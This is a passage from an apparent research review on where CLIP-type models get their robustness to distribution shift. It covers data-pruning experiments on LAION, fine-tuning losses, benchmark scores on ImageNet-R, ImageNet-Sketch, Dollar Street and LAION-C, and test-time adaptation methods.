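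Networks learn ImageNet's classes less efficiently from captions than from labels, so the fair comparison is with the label-trained networks of similar ImageNet accuracy, in the rows just above and below. The caption-trained network does no better than these on renditions and slightly worse on sketches. Giving it OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised its ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but added no effective robustness.

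A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP-type models trained on it do show some effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a transformer that had learned from the images alone through SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to get rough labels for 1.7 million of the images, and trained the transformer on those. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so replacing the language model with a string search lost almost no robustness.

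The contrastive loss and the prompts did not explain much of CLIP's robustness either. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet without captions had little or no effective robustness. Over a hundred trials tested different prompts, including some that surrounded the class name with random words. Changing the prompts sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set.

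Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution, meaning the kind of images it was trained on. Captions matter indirectly, because they allow training on varied images that nobody has labelled.

The ImageNet-Captions experiment is the strongest part of this argument. It also avoids Shi and colleagues' objection to comparing models trained on different images, since the images were identical. The case against training set size as an explanation is weaker, because it rests on the earlier experiments, which used subsets of datasets far smaller than CLIP's. The caption experiments were small too, and their networks recognised very few sketches. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences from typical models makes it robust.

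### Six sources of web images

If the kind of image matters most, training on web images from different sources should give different results. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six public sources, each with 5 to 15 million images: YFCC from Flickr, LAION and Conceptual Captions from general web pages, RedCaps from Reddit, WIT from Wikipedia, and stock images from Shutterstock.

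On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line. On the other test sets they differed, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on ImageNet-R. RedCaps comes from forums chosen because people mostly post photographs there, so it makes sense that it helped more with unusual photographs than with renditions.

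Models trained on 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources, so mixing the sources didn't combine their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's, and using all 30 million images gave the same result as using half of them. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, also gave results on the equal mixture's line. A researcher can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without training a new model on the combined data.

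Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem that has two classes and a linear classifier. Let θ be the direction in which the two classes differ in the training data, θ₁ the same direction in the ordinary test set and θ₂ in the shifted one. In each test set, ρ measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise. After the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which Miller and colleagues had also used, the two accuracies are related by

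Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(acc₁), where k = cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁)

The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose ρ₁ = ρ₂ and one source has a cosine of 0.8 with the ordinary test set and 0.4 with the shifted one. Then k = 0.5, and a model with 84% accuracy on ordinary images has 69% on shifted ones. A source with a cosine of 0.6 for both has k = 1, so its models are as accurate on shifted images as on ordinary ones.

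The value of k doesn't depend on the number of training images or the training method. Adding more images of the same kind raises both accuracies but keeps the model on the same line. Only a different kind of image changes θ. Mixing two sources averages their directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting k lies between those of the two sources.

They describe mixing as diluting the robustness of the better source. Even so, a model trained on the mixture can recognise more sketches than one trained on the better source alone, despite lying on a lower line, if the extra images raise its ImageNet accuracy enough. The argument against mixing is strongest when the total number of images is fixed, as it was in most of their experiments.

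### Removing the closest matches

The differences between sources raise the possibility that CLIP does well on sketches because its training set contains the same sketches or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP.

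They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine between their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. The score runs from −1 to 1, and pictures with a high score tend to share both subject and style. For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is the score of the closest training image:

S(t, D) = max s(t, x) over all images x in D

About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, or roughly 1,500 drawings, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in the ImageNet training set. Of the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, 2.67% had near duplicates in the ImageNet training set and 0.14% had them in LAION-400M. Most sketches and renditions without duplicates were also closer to an image in LAION than to any in ImageNet.

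A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that more closely resembled its training images. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match had a similarity score of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. This correlation doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, since a clear, conventional drawing of a banana is probably easy to recognise and also likely to resemble many other drawings online.

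Retraining gave better evidence. To save computation, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues first removed redundant images from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million (LAION-200M) and barely affected accuracy. They then removed another 50, 100 or 150 million images in different orders and retrained models on the rest. Accuracy on sketches fell much faster when they removed the images most similar to the sketches first than when they removed images at random. When they started with the least similar images, they could remove half of LAION-200M with almost no loss of accuracy.

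Removing 50 million images takes out far more than close matches, so the main experiment used a narrower rule. It makes LAION no closer to a test set than ImageNet is:

1. For each test image t, find its nearest-neighbour similarity to the ImageNet training set.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to t than that.
3. Add the ImageNet training photographs, with captions of the form "a photo of a …", so that the closest remaining match is exactly as close as it is in ImageNet.

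For example, if a lighthouse sketch's best match in ImageNet scores 0.6, a LAION sketch that scores 0.7 must be removed, while one that scores 0.55 can stay. The researchers trained a new CLIP model on each pruned set.

| Training data | LAION images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
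| pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| pruned for six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on renditions by 3.4 points. Each also lowered accuracy on the other set, as expected, since both sets contain drawings. The other four test sets consist of photographs. Pruning for any one of them removed fewer than 400,000 images and made little difference to accuracy.

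A network trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches. The pruned model recognised 44.8%, so removing every close match from the training data left about 85% of CLIP's advantage intact. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images is one cause of CLIP's performance but not the main one, and that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its training data is large and diverse.

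The results support the claim about close matches but not the explanation in terms of better features. The image that scored 0.55 is still a sketch of a lighthouse, and the training set still held millions of other drawings. The researchers acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained. They noted that measuring performance on a truly unfamiliar style would require a reliable way to find every image in that style, which they considered too ill-defined to attempt at the time.

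### Removing the whole style

A year later, some of the same researchers attempted this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish sample contamination, where the training set contains copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style. If the test uses drawings of lighthouses, a drawing of a teapot in the training set is only domain contamination.

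To separate the styles, the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. They labelled an image natural if it had fine, realistic texture, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in a sketch, painting or graphic. Collages, pages of text and other unclear cases were labelled ambiguous. The researchers then trained classifiers on the labelled LAION images and tuned them so that about 98% of the images assigned to a class in a validation set belonged there. They ran the classifiers on LAION-200M and left out the less certain images, which produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

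The classifiers also made it possible to check what the 2023 pruning had left behind.

| Training set | Renditions, cautious count | Renditions, looser estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M, pruned for six test sets | 6.4% | 11.8% |

By either count, the pruning had removed only a fifth to a quarter of the renditions. About 12 million clear cases remained, hundreds of times the number of images in ImageNet-R.

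Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained new CLIP models on LAION-Natural and on an equal number of random LAION images. They tested the models on ImageNet-based sets and on DomainNet, which shows the same classes as photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches and quick doodles. Many of these test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. At least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R counted as natural, probably because a photograph of a sculpture or a toy can have realistic texture. The researchers therefore removed images of the wrong kind from each set. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

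| 57 million training images | Five sets of photographs | Seven sets of renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. A filter this strict could also have left natural images that were worse training material for some unrelated reason, and the two replacement rows control for that. Swapping in renditions more than restored the lost accuracy, so their absence is by far the most likely cause of the loss.

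With training sets of both 4 million and 57 million images, accuracy on most rendition sets fell to around 40% of what training on random LAION images gave. The researchers expect the pattern to hold at larger sizes, but this is an extrapolation, since CLIP's original training set was seven times as large as the largest one here.

They say that their result directly challenges the 2023 study. The measurements don't conflict, because the two studies removed different images. The 2023 study removed close matches, which tests whether CLIP depends on having seen nearly the same picture, and mostly it doesn't. Their own study removed the whole style and found that CLIP recognises drawings badly after learning almost entirely from realistic images. The 2023 explanation does have to be given up. CLIP's training set in that study still had 12 million renditions to learn from, so we don't need to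 credit it with unusually general features.

The new result also makes the conclusion of Fang and colleagues more specific by showing that robustness to renditions depends largely on whether the training images include renditions. That doesn't explain CLIP's advantage on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so the advantage there must come from something about the web photographs themselves. Captions may still play some part, since Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues cite work by Xue and colleagues suggesting that rich captions contribute to robustness.

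Neither study shows whether a model must train on drawings of an object to recognise that object in a drawing. The 2023 paper raised the possibility that CLIP might learn what drawings are like from sketches of cats, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a sketched dog. Testing this would require removing every drawing of some classes while keeping the drawings of others, but the 2024 experiment removed the drawings of every class.

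Some renditions probably slipped through the filter. In a separate test sample, only 95% of the images classified as natural were natural, so LAION-Natural could include up to 3 million ambiguous images or renditions. If so, 17.8% overestimates what CLIP can do without seeing the style.

When further experiments varied the mix of natural images and renditions but kept the total number of images fixed, a roughly balanced mix gave the best results across both kinds of test. The recommended range in the paper's text is one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio. In another series, the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of natural images. The more natural images the model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on natural images therefore improves accuracy on renditions, but much less efficiently than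 training on renditions does.

### What happens after fine-tuning

Most users don't apply a pretrained model as it is. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images for their own task. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, measured how much robustness survives this. They took models that had already been trained on ImageNet-1K, fine-tuned each on one of eight shifted test sets, and tested it on the other seven. The robustness improvement from fine-tuning on set i is the average change in accuracy on the rest:

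RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ (accuracy on set j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on set j before), for j ≠ i

The mean over all eight choices of i is the mRI. These are the results for a ViT-B/16 transformer, with accuracy before fine-tuning in the middle columns:

| Pretraining data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 79.2% | 38.0% | 28.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | 84.5% | 56.8% | 43.2% | −5.5 |
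| OpenAI's 400 million images | 85.3% | 65.9% | 50.9% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion images | 85.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% | −38.1 |

The models with the most pretraining data were the most robust at first, but ordinary fine-tuning made them the least robust. They then did worse on the shifted sets than the model trained only on ImageNet-1K.

Hwang and colleagues ruled out the unusual styles of the fine-tuning images as the cause, because fine-tuning on ImageNet's own validation photographs led to a similar collapse. The size of the fine-tuning set seems to matter more. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on subsets of the ImageNet training photographs, small subsets did severe damage, and changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't prevent it. CLIP models pretrained on 12 or 15 million images lost 7.1 and 2.6 points, compared with 24.1 for OpenAI's model with the same kind of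 image encoder. Why larger pretraining sets should make a model more vulnerable remains unexplained.

Training only the last layer of the LAION-2B model limited the average loss to 2.0 points, though the model usually learned less about the new images. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models had worked well for CLIP models fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, but here it still left a loss of 21.6 points.

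Before fine-tuning, this transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-R was 18.8 points higher with ImageNet-21K pretraining than without it, compared with a gain of 1.1 points for the ResNet-50 in 2020. Both transformers in this comparison used the same augmentation and regularisation. Djolonga and colleagues had found that larger networks and longer training get more out of extra images, which may account for part of the difference. ImageNet-21K may also have more renditions than ImageNet-1K. The claim that ImageNet-21K pretraining barely helps with renditions therefore holds for the 2020 ResNet-50 but not for networks in general.

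Even so, fine-tuning the ImageNet-1K transformer on the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 28.0% to 46.7%. This was slightly higher than with pretraining on all of ImageNet-21K, which contains millions of general images. Some of that gain is spurious because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share drawings. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 79.2% to 69.8%.

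For shifts between photographs, the amount of pretraining data seems to matter more than its content. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and other collections, fine-tuned them on the iWildCam wildlife photographs, and tested them on pictures from new camera traps. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave no benefit, but 25,000 made the networks noticeably more robust than training on iWildCam alone, even though fine-tuning used 129,000 images. Adding more pretraining images helped further. With the total number of images fixed, it made no difference whether they came from many classes or few. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were about as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, although the task was to identify animals. Content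 did have some effect, since pretraining on natural images helped much more than pretraining on ten times as many computer-generated fractals.

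## Tests of web-trained models on geography and newly built shifts

The best ResNet-50 in the 2020 experiments misclassified more than half of the renditions in ImageNet-R. The largest models trained on captioned web images now misclassify about one in thirty. Their accuracy on household photographs from around the world has improved much more slowly. Researchers have also had to invent new distortions to test such models on something unfamiliar.

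### Scores on renditions and sketches since 2022

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, compared the strongest CLIP-type models with their own family, PE. All the scores are zero-shot.

| Model | Image encoder, parameters | Captioned training images | Image width in pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa (2022) | 1.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 576 | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
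| PE, base | 0.1 billion | 5.4 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 0.1 billion | 10 billion | 224 | 78.2% | 91.7% | 68.9% |
| PE, large | 0.3 billion | 5.4 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 95.2% | 73.4% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.3 billion | 10 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 17.5 billion | 2 billion | 224 | 83.8% | 95.7% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
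| PE, giant | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

The PE models also trained on 22 million videos with machine-written captions.

The top scores have hardly changed since 2022. The giant SigLIP 2 beats CoCa by 0.1 points on renditions and trails it by 0.2 on sketches. A score of 96.5% on 30,000 images has a sampling margin of about ±0.2 points, so the three best models can no longer be ranked by their ImageNet-R scores. The dataset still separates small models from large ones, since the base PE model makes over three times as many mistakes on renditions as the giant one. Other old sets leave more room for improvement. The two large models differ by only 0.5 points on ImageNet-R, but on ImageNet-A PE scores 89.0% and the other scores 84.3%.

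Training choices still matter at this scale. Bolya and colleagues started from a plain CLIP recipe and changed one thing at a time, keeping the 2.3 billion training images and the computing budget fixed. Ending the training on larger images added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on an average of ImageNet and five shifted sets. Data augmentation, in the form of heavy cropping, mirroring, and random changes of brightness and saturation, added 0.7 points to that average and 2.4 on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions.

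Better captions may reduce the number of images a model needs. *TuringViT* (2026), from the car maker Xpeng, describes a model trained on about 850 million captioned images. The developers used other models to write several captions for each image and kept the one that best distinguished it from other images. The model averages 83.6% on six zero-shot classification sets, which the paper says beats SigLIP 2 with a tenth of the data. Bolya and colleagues report an average of 86.2% on six sets for the giant version of SigLIP 2, so if these are the same six, the claim can only hold for smaller versions.

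### Why published scores disagree

Some papers report linear-probe scores instead of zero-shot scores. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on ImageNet photographs with the image encoder fixed, like the one Radford and colleagues added to CLIP. Models trained without captions usually need one because they have no text encoder to compare images with class names. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear-probe results for its own caption-free model, which has 7 billion parameters, and for several models that Bolya and colleagues tested zero-shot.

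| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot / probe | ImageNet-R, zero-shot / probe | ImageNet-Sketch, zero-shot / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE, giant | 85.4% / 89.3% | 96.5% / 92.2% | 76.5% / 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 85.0% / 89.1% | 96.6% / 92.2% | 77.4% / 71.8% |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 83.8% / 87.9% | 95.7% / 85.2% | 74.7% / 64.0% |
| DINOv3 | none / 88.4% | none / 91.1% | none / 71.3% |
| DINOv2 | none / 87.3% | none / 81.1% | none / 65.4% |

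The probe raised every caption-trained model's score on photographs and lowered its scores on renditions and sketches, as it had for the original CLIP. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on photographs uses cues, such as colour, that many drawings lack. Image size can't explain the difference for PE, which took images of the same size in both tests.

Comparing DINOv3's 91.1% with PE's zero-shot 96.5% therefore overstates PE's lead, which is 1.1 points when both use a probe. Probes also show that ImageNet-R still separates models trained without captions. DINOv3 beats its predecessor by 10 points on renditions but only 1.1 on ordinary photographs. Scores varied even more in *DINOv2* (2023), where probes on ImageNet-R ranged from 34.4% for MAE, a model trained on ImageNet alone to fill in hidden parts of images, to 87.8% for an open version of CLIP.

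Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the class descriptions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch, so the wording names the style of the images. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small CLIP model recognised 73.9% of renditions in the basic setting and 77.6% with an ensemble, presumably an average over many wordings. This 3.7-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the large models above.

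ImageNet-R's shorter list of classes also raises scores, because a model picks the most probable of 200 classes and can't wrongly choose one of ImageNet's other 800. A lower score on ImageNet-Sketch therefore doesn't mean that sketches are harder for the model than paintings.

The same model name can refer to different versions. Modi and colleagues report 73.2% on ImageNet-R for a model called CoCa, while the table by Bolya and colleagues lists 96.5%. The lower score presumably belongs to a smaller public version.

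### How much room is left

The giant SigLIP 2 misclassifies about 1,000 of the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R and 11,500 of the 50,889 sketches. Some of these must be label errors or pictures that fit two classes, but a model's score alone can't show how many. The model agrees with 96.6% of ImageNet-R's labels, which suggests that at most 3.4% of them are wrong, unless it makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the images.

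Relabeling ordinary photographs can change a model's measured accuracy. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the giant model's zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set is 85.0% with the original labels and 88.5% with ReaL, a revised set of labels for the same photographs. In the linear-probe tests, PE beats DINOv3 by 0.9 points with the original labels, but both score 90.4% with ReaL.

If ImageNet-Sketch had label faults on a similar scale, correcting them would raise the score from 77% to about 81%. Many errors would remain, and fine distinctions between classes probably explain a lot of them. The giant PE model recognises only 85.4% of ordinary photographs when choosing among all 1,000 classes, and similar dog breeds are even harder to tell apart in black-and-white drawings. The change of style now lowers the best models' accuracy relatively little. The giant PE model scores 8.9 points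 lower on sketches than on photographs, compared with 16 points lower for the original CLIP and 51 for the ResNet-101 that matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy.

But the labels may well be less accurate for the sketches than for the photographs, given the faults that Hendrycks and colleagues found in the part they checked. CoCa, SigLIP 2 and PE were trained on different collections, yet all three score between 76% and 78% on the sketches. Label errors may be limiting their scores, or models of this type may just share the same weaknesses. Having people label the sketches that all three models get wrong would help distinguish between these explanations.

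### Household objects around the world

Outside researchers can't repeat the 2020 test on French storefronts, but they can test geography in a different way with two public datasets, Dollar Street and GeoDE. According to *No Filter* (2024), Dollar Street has 38,479 images of 289 household items from 63 countries. The images come from homes that differ greatly in income, some of which have no internet access. GeoDE has equal numbers of photographs of everyday objects from each of six world regions.

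These images test whether a model recognises an object in its local form. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) gives the example of toilets in Nepal, which are often squat toilets. A model trained on Western toilets may not recognise a squat toilet.

The SigLIP 2 paper reports accuracy on both sets for models of several sizes. It also breaks down the Dollar Street results by household income and gives the largest difference in accuracy between any two income levels. The next table lists these figures with the same models' ImageNet-R scores from Bolya and colleagues. SigLIP is the predecessor of SigLIP 2.

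| Model | ImageNet-R | GeoDE | Dollar Street | Largest income gap on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 90.2% | 92.4% | 50.1% | 31.2 points |
| SigLIP 2, base | 91.7% | 92.9% | 53.4% | 31.0 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 95.7% | 95.1% | 55.4% | 30.4 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 96.6% | 95.7% | 57.2% | 28.3 |

From the first row to the last, the error on renditions fell by about two-thirds, from 9.8% to 3.4%. The error on Dollar Street fell by only a seventh, and the income gap by less than a tenth. Progress on renditions is therefore weak evidence of progress on household objects.

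More varied training data also did little to narrow the income gap. SigLIP 2's developers added text in many languages, partly to help the model recognise a wider range of cultures. At one model size, this and other changes raised accuracy on Dollar Street from 52.1% to 55.2% but narrowed the income gap only from 32.0 to 31.1 points. The paper describes the benefits for such disparities as very minor or absent.

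*DataComp* (2023) compared accuracy for the worst-served group with overall accuracy and found smaller gaps on GeoDE than on Dollar Street, both for web-trained models and for networks trained on ImageNet. This fits the idea that income matters more than region but can't show it, because the two datasets contain different objects. Scores on GeoDE are also high, which leaves less room for a gap.

Increasing web training data beyond 10 billion examples barely improves object recognition on GeoDE. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports errors of 6.0%, 4.9% and 4.8% for training sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. The last tenfold increase helped more with predicting which country a photograph came from, reducing the error from 50.2% to 47.6%.

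To compare models on Dollar Street, researchers map 96 of its topics to ImageNet classes, and the match is often loose. The low scores may partly reflect that mapping rather than unfamiliar objects, and poorer homes may have more objects that fit the available class names badly. But the DataComp models did worse than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street itself, so suitable training data can correct at least some of the errors. Koh and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for wheat fields.

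Dollar Street scores also vary with the test procedure. The giant SigLIP 2 model scores 57.2% in its developers' test and 59.3% in Bolya and colleagues' 58-class version. The giant PE model scores 62.3% in the 58-class version, so Dollar Street can distinguish these two models, while ImageNet-R cannot. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five choices, which gives even higher scores.

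### Distortions made for web-trained models

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how web-trained models handle unfamiliar images, because its corruptions, such as blur, noise and JPEG damage, are common online. A search of the LAION web collection for these corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. They also cite evidence that the collection contains many sketches and other renditions.

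They therefore designed six distortions they thought would be very rare on the web, and applied each at five intensities to ImageNet validation photographs. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, and used 273 photographs per category, for a total of about 131,000 test images.

To compare the models with people, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two seconds after each one to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities of distortion. The best model differs from row to row.

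| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent strokes redraw it | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and the colours separate | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become much lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
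| Geometric shapes | Hundreds of shapes cover it | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Hundreds of small patches from other photographs cover it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model overall, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues give 55.2% for the "best human observer", but this is the average of the best scores on each of the six distortions. Each student apparently saw only two distortions, so the figure combines scores from different people, each the best of about six students.

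The models' lead comes mostly from the last three distortions and may not reflect better object recognition. The stickers hide about two-thirds of the object at the mildest intensity and over 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models exploit the visible background, which people may not think to use. They also suggest that EVA benefits from having trained on images with hidden parts. If so, the stickers and shapes were more familiar to EVA than the designers intended.

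Those two distortions both cover most of the object, but the models' results on them are also hard to attribute to one ability. BEiT-v2, another transformer, scored 43.8% with stickers and 11.8% with geometric shapes, while a CLIP-based transformer scored 24.6% with stickers and 64.4% with geometric shapes.

It is uncertain how unfamiliar LAION-C's distortions are to web-trained models. As evidence that they are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues point out that models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. They also compared each test set's image features with LAION's using the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger for collections that differ more. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. But heavier distortion makes images harder to classify and changes their features even if a model has seen that kind of distortion before. Photo mosaics and glitch art are also established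 genres online, so LAION probably contains some of both.

The distortions leave enough information to recognise most objects. Training on the shift itself was very effective, as it was with renditions. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on distorted ImageNet training photographs, its accuracy on images with vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%.

ImageNet-C is still somewhat useful for ranking models. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that about five out of six pairs of models ranked in the same order on both datasets.

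Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal chat models. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person's score. Both models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for newer models, but on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the benchmark's in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. These models were tested without training on the benchmark, so the out-of-distribution puzzles may simply be harder.

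All six LAION-C distortions are synthetic, so the set is a successor to ImageNet-C and can't replace a set of renditions. For example, a model's score on photographs covered in stickers doesn't show whether the model would recognise an embroidered strawberry.

### What the old sets are still good for

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch remain standard test sets in research on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled images it receives in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods on the same small CLIP model. Some methods briefly retrain part of the model, some keep a record of earlier test images, and others only combine predictions for several altered copies of one image.

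| Method | What it adjusts | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 74.0% | 46.1% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The text embedding of each class | 79.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | An estimate of how common each class is | 75.5% | 52.1% | 29.4% |
| BATCLIP | The model's own layers | 76.0% | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| BCA | Running statistics for each class | 75.3% | 35.8% | 3.9% |

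TPS did best on renditions, OnZeta on sketches and BATCLIP on corruptions. Huang and colleagues conclude that no approach is best for every shift, as Hendrycks and colleagues found for training methods in 2020. Both older sets are worth running because their results can differ. BCA gained 1.3 points on renditions but lost 10.3 on sketches, even though ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

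For a model of this size, neither set is close to saturated. Stronger models leave much less room for improvement, as results from Modi and colleagues show. For each test image, their method trains a small network to reproduce the large model's internal features, then uses the small network's prediction. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.9% to 83.1% with the small CLIP model, but only from 90.3% to 93.4% with SigLIP, removing about a third of the errors in both cases. Removing a third of the giant SigLIP 2's errors would raise accuracy by about one point, which label errors could easily hide.

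Researchers also use both sets to check fine-tuning for side effects. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on ImageNet to resist adversarial attacks and then testing them on 15 other datasets, including these two. Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove much of a model's accuracy on drawings, and a drop from 96% is easy to see even though an improvement would be hard to detect.

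The case against the old sets is strongest when developers use them to claim that a large web-trained model is robust in general. Models have scored high on ImageNet-R while the income gap on Dollar Street stayed nearly constant. Renditions are also not out-of-distribution for a model that trained on millions of them. Google's training collections for CoCa and SigLIP 2 are private, so outsiders can't count the renditions in them or retrain the models without them. For those models, 96.5% on ImageNet-R is good evidence that they recognise drawings, toys and tattoos, but weak evidence of how they handle kinds of pictures they haven't seen.
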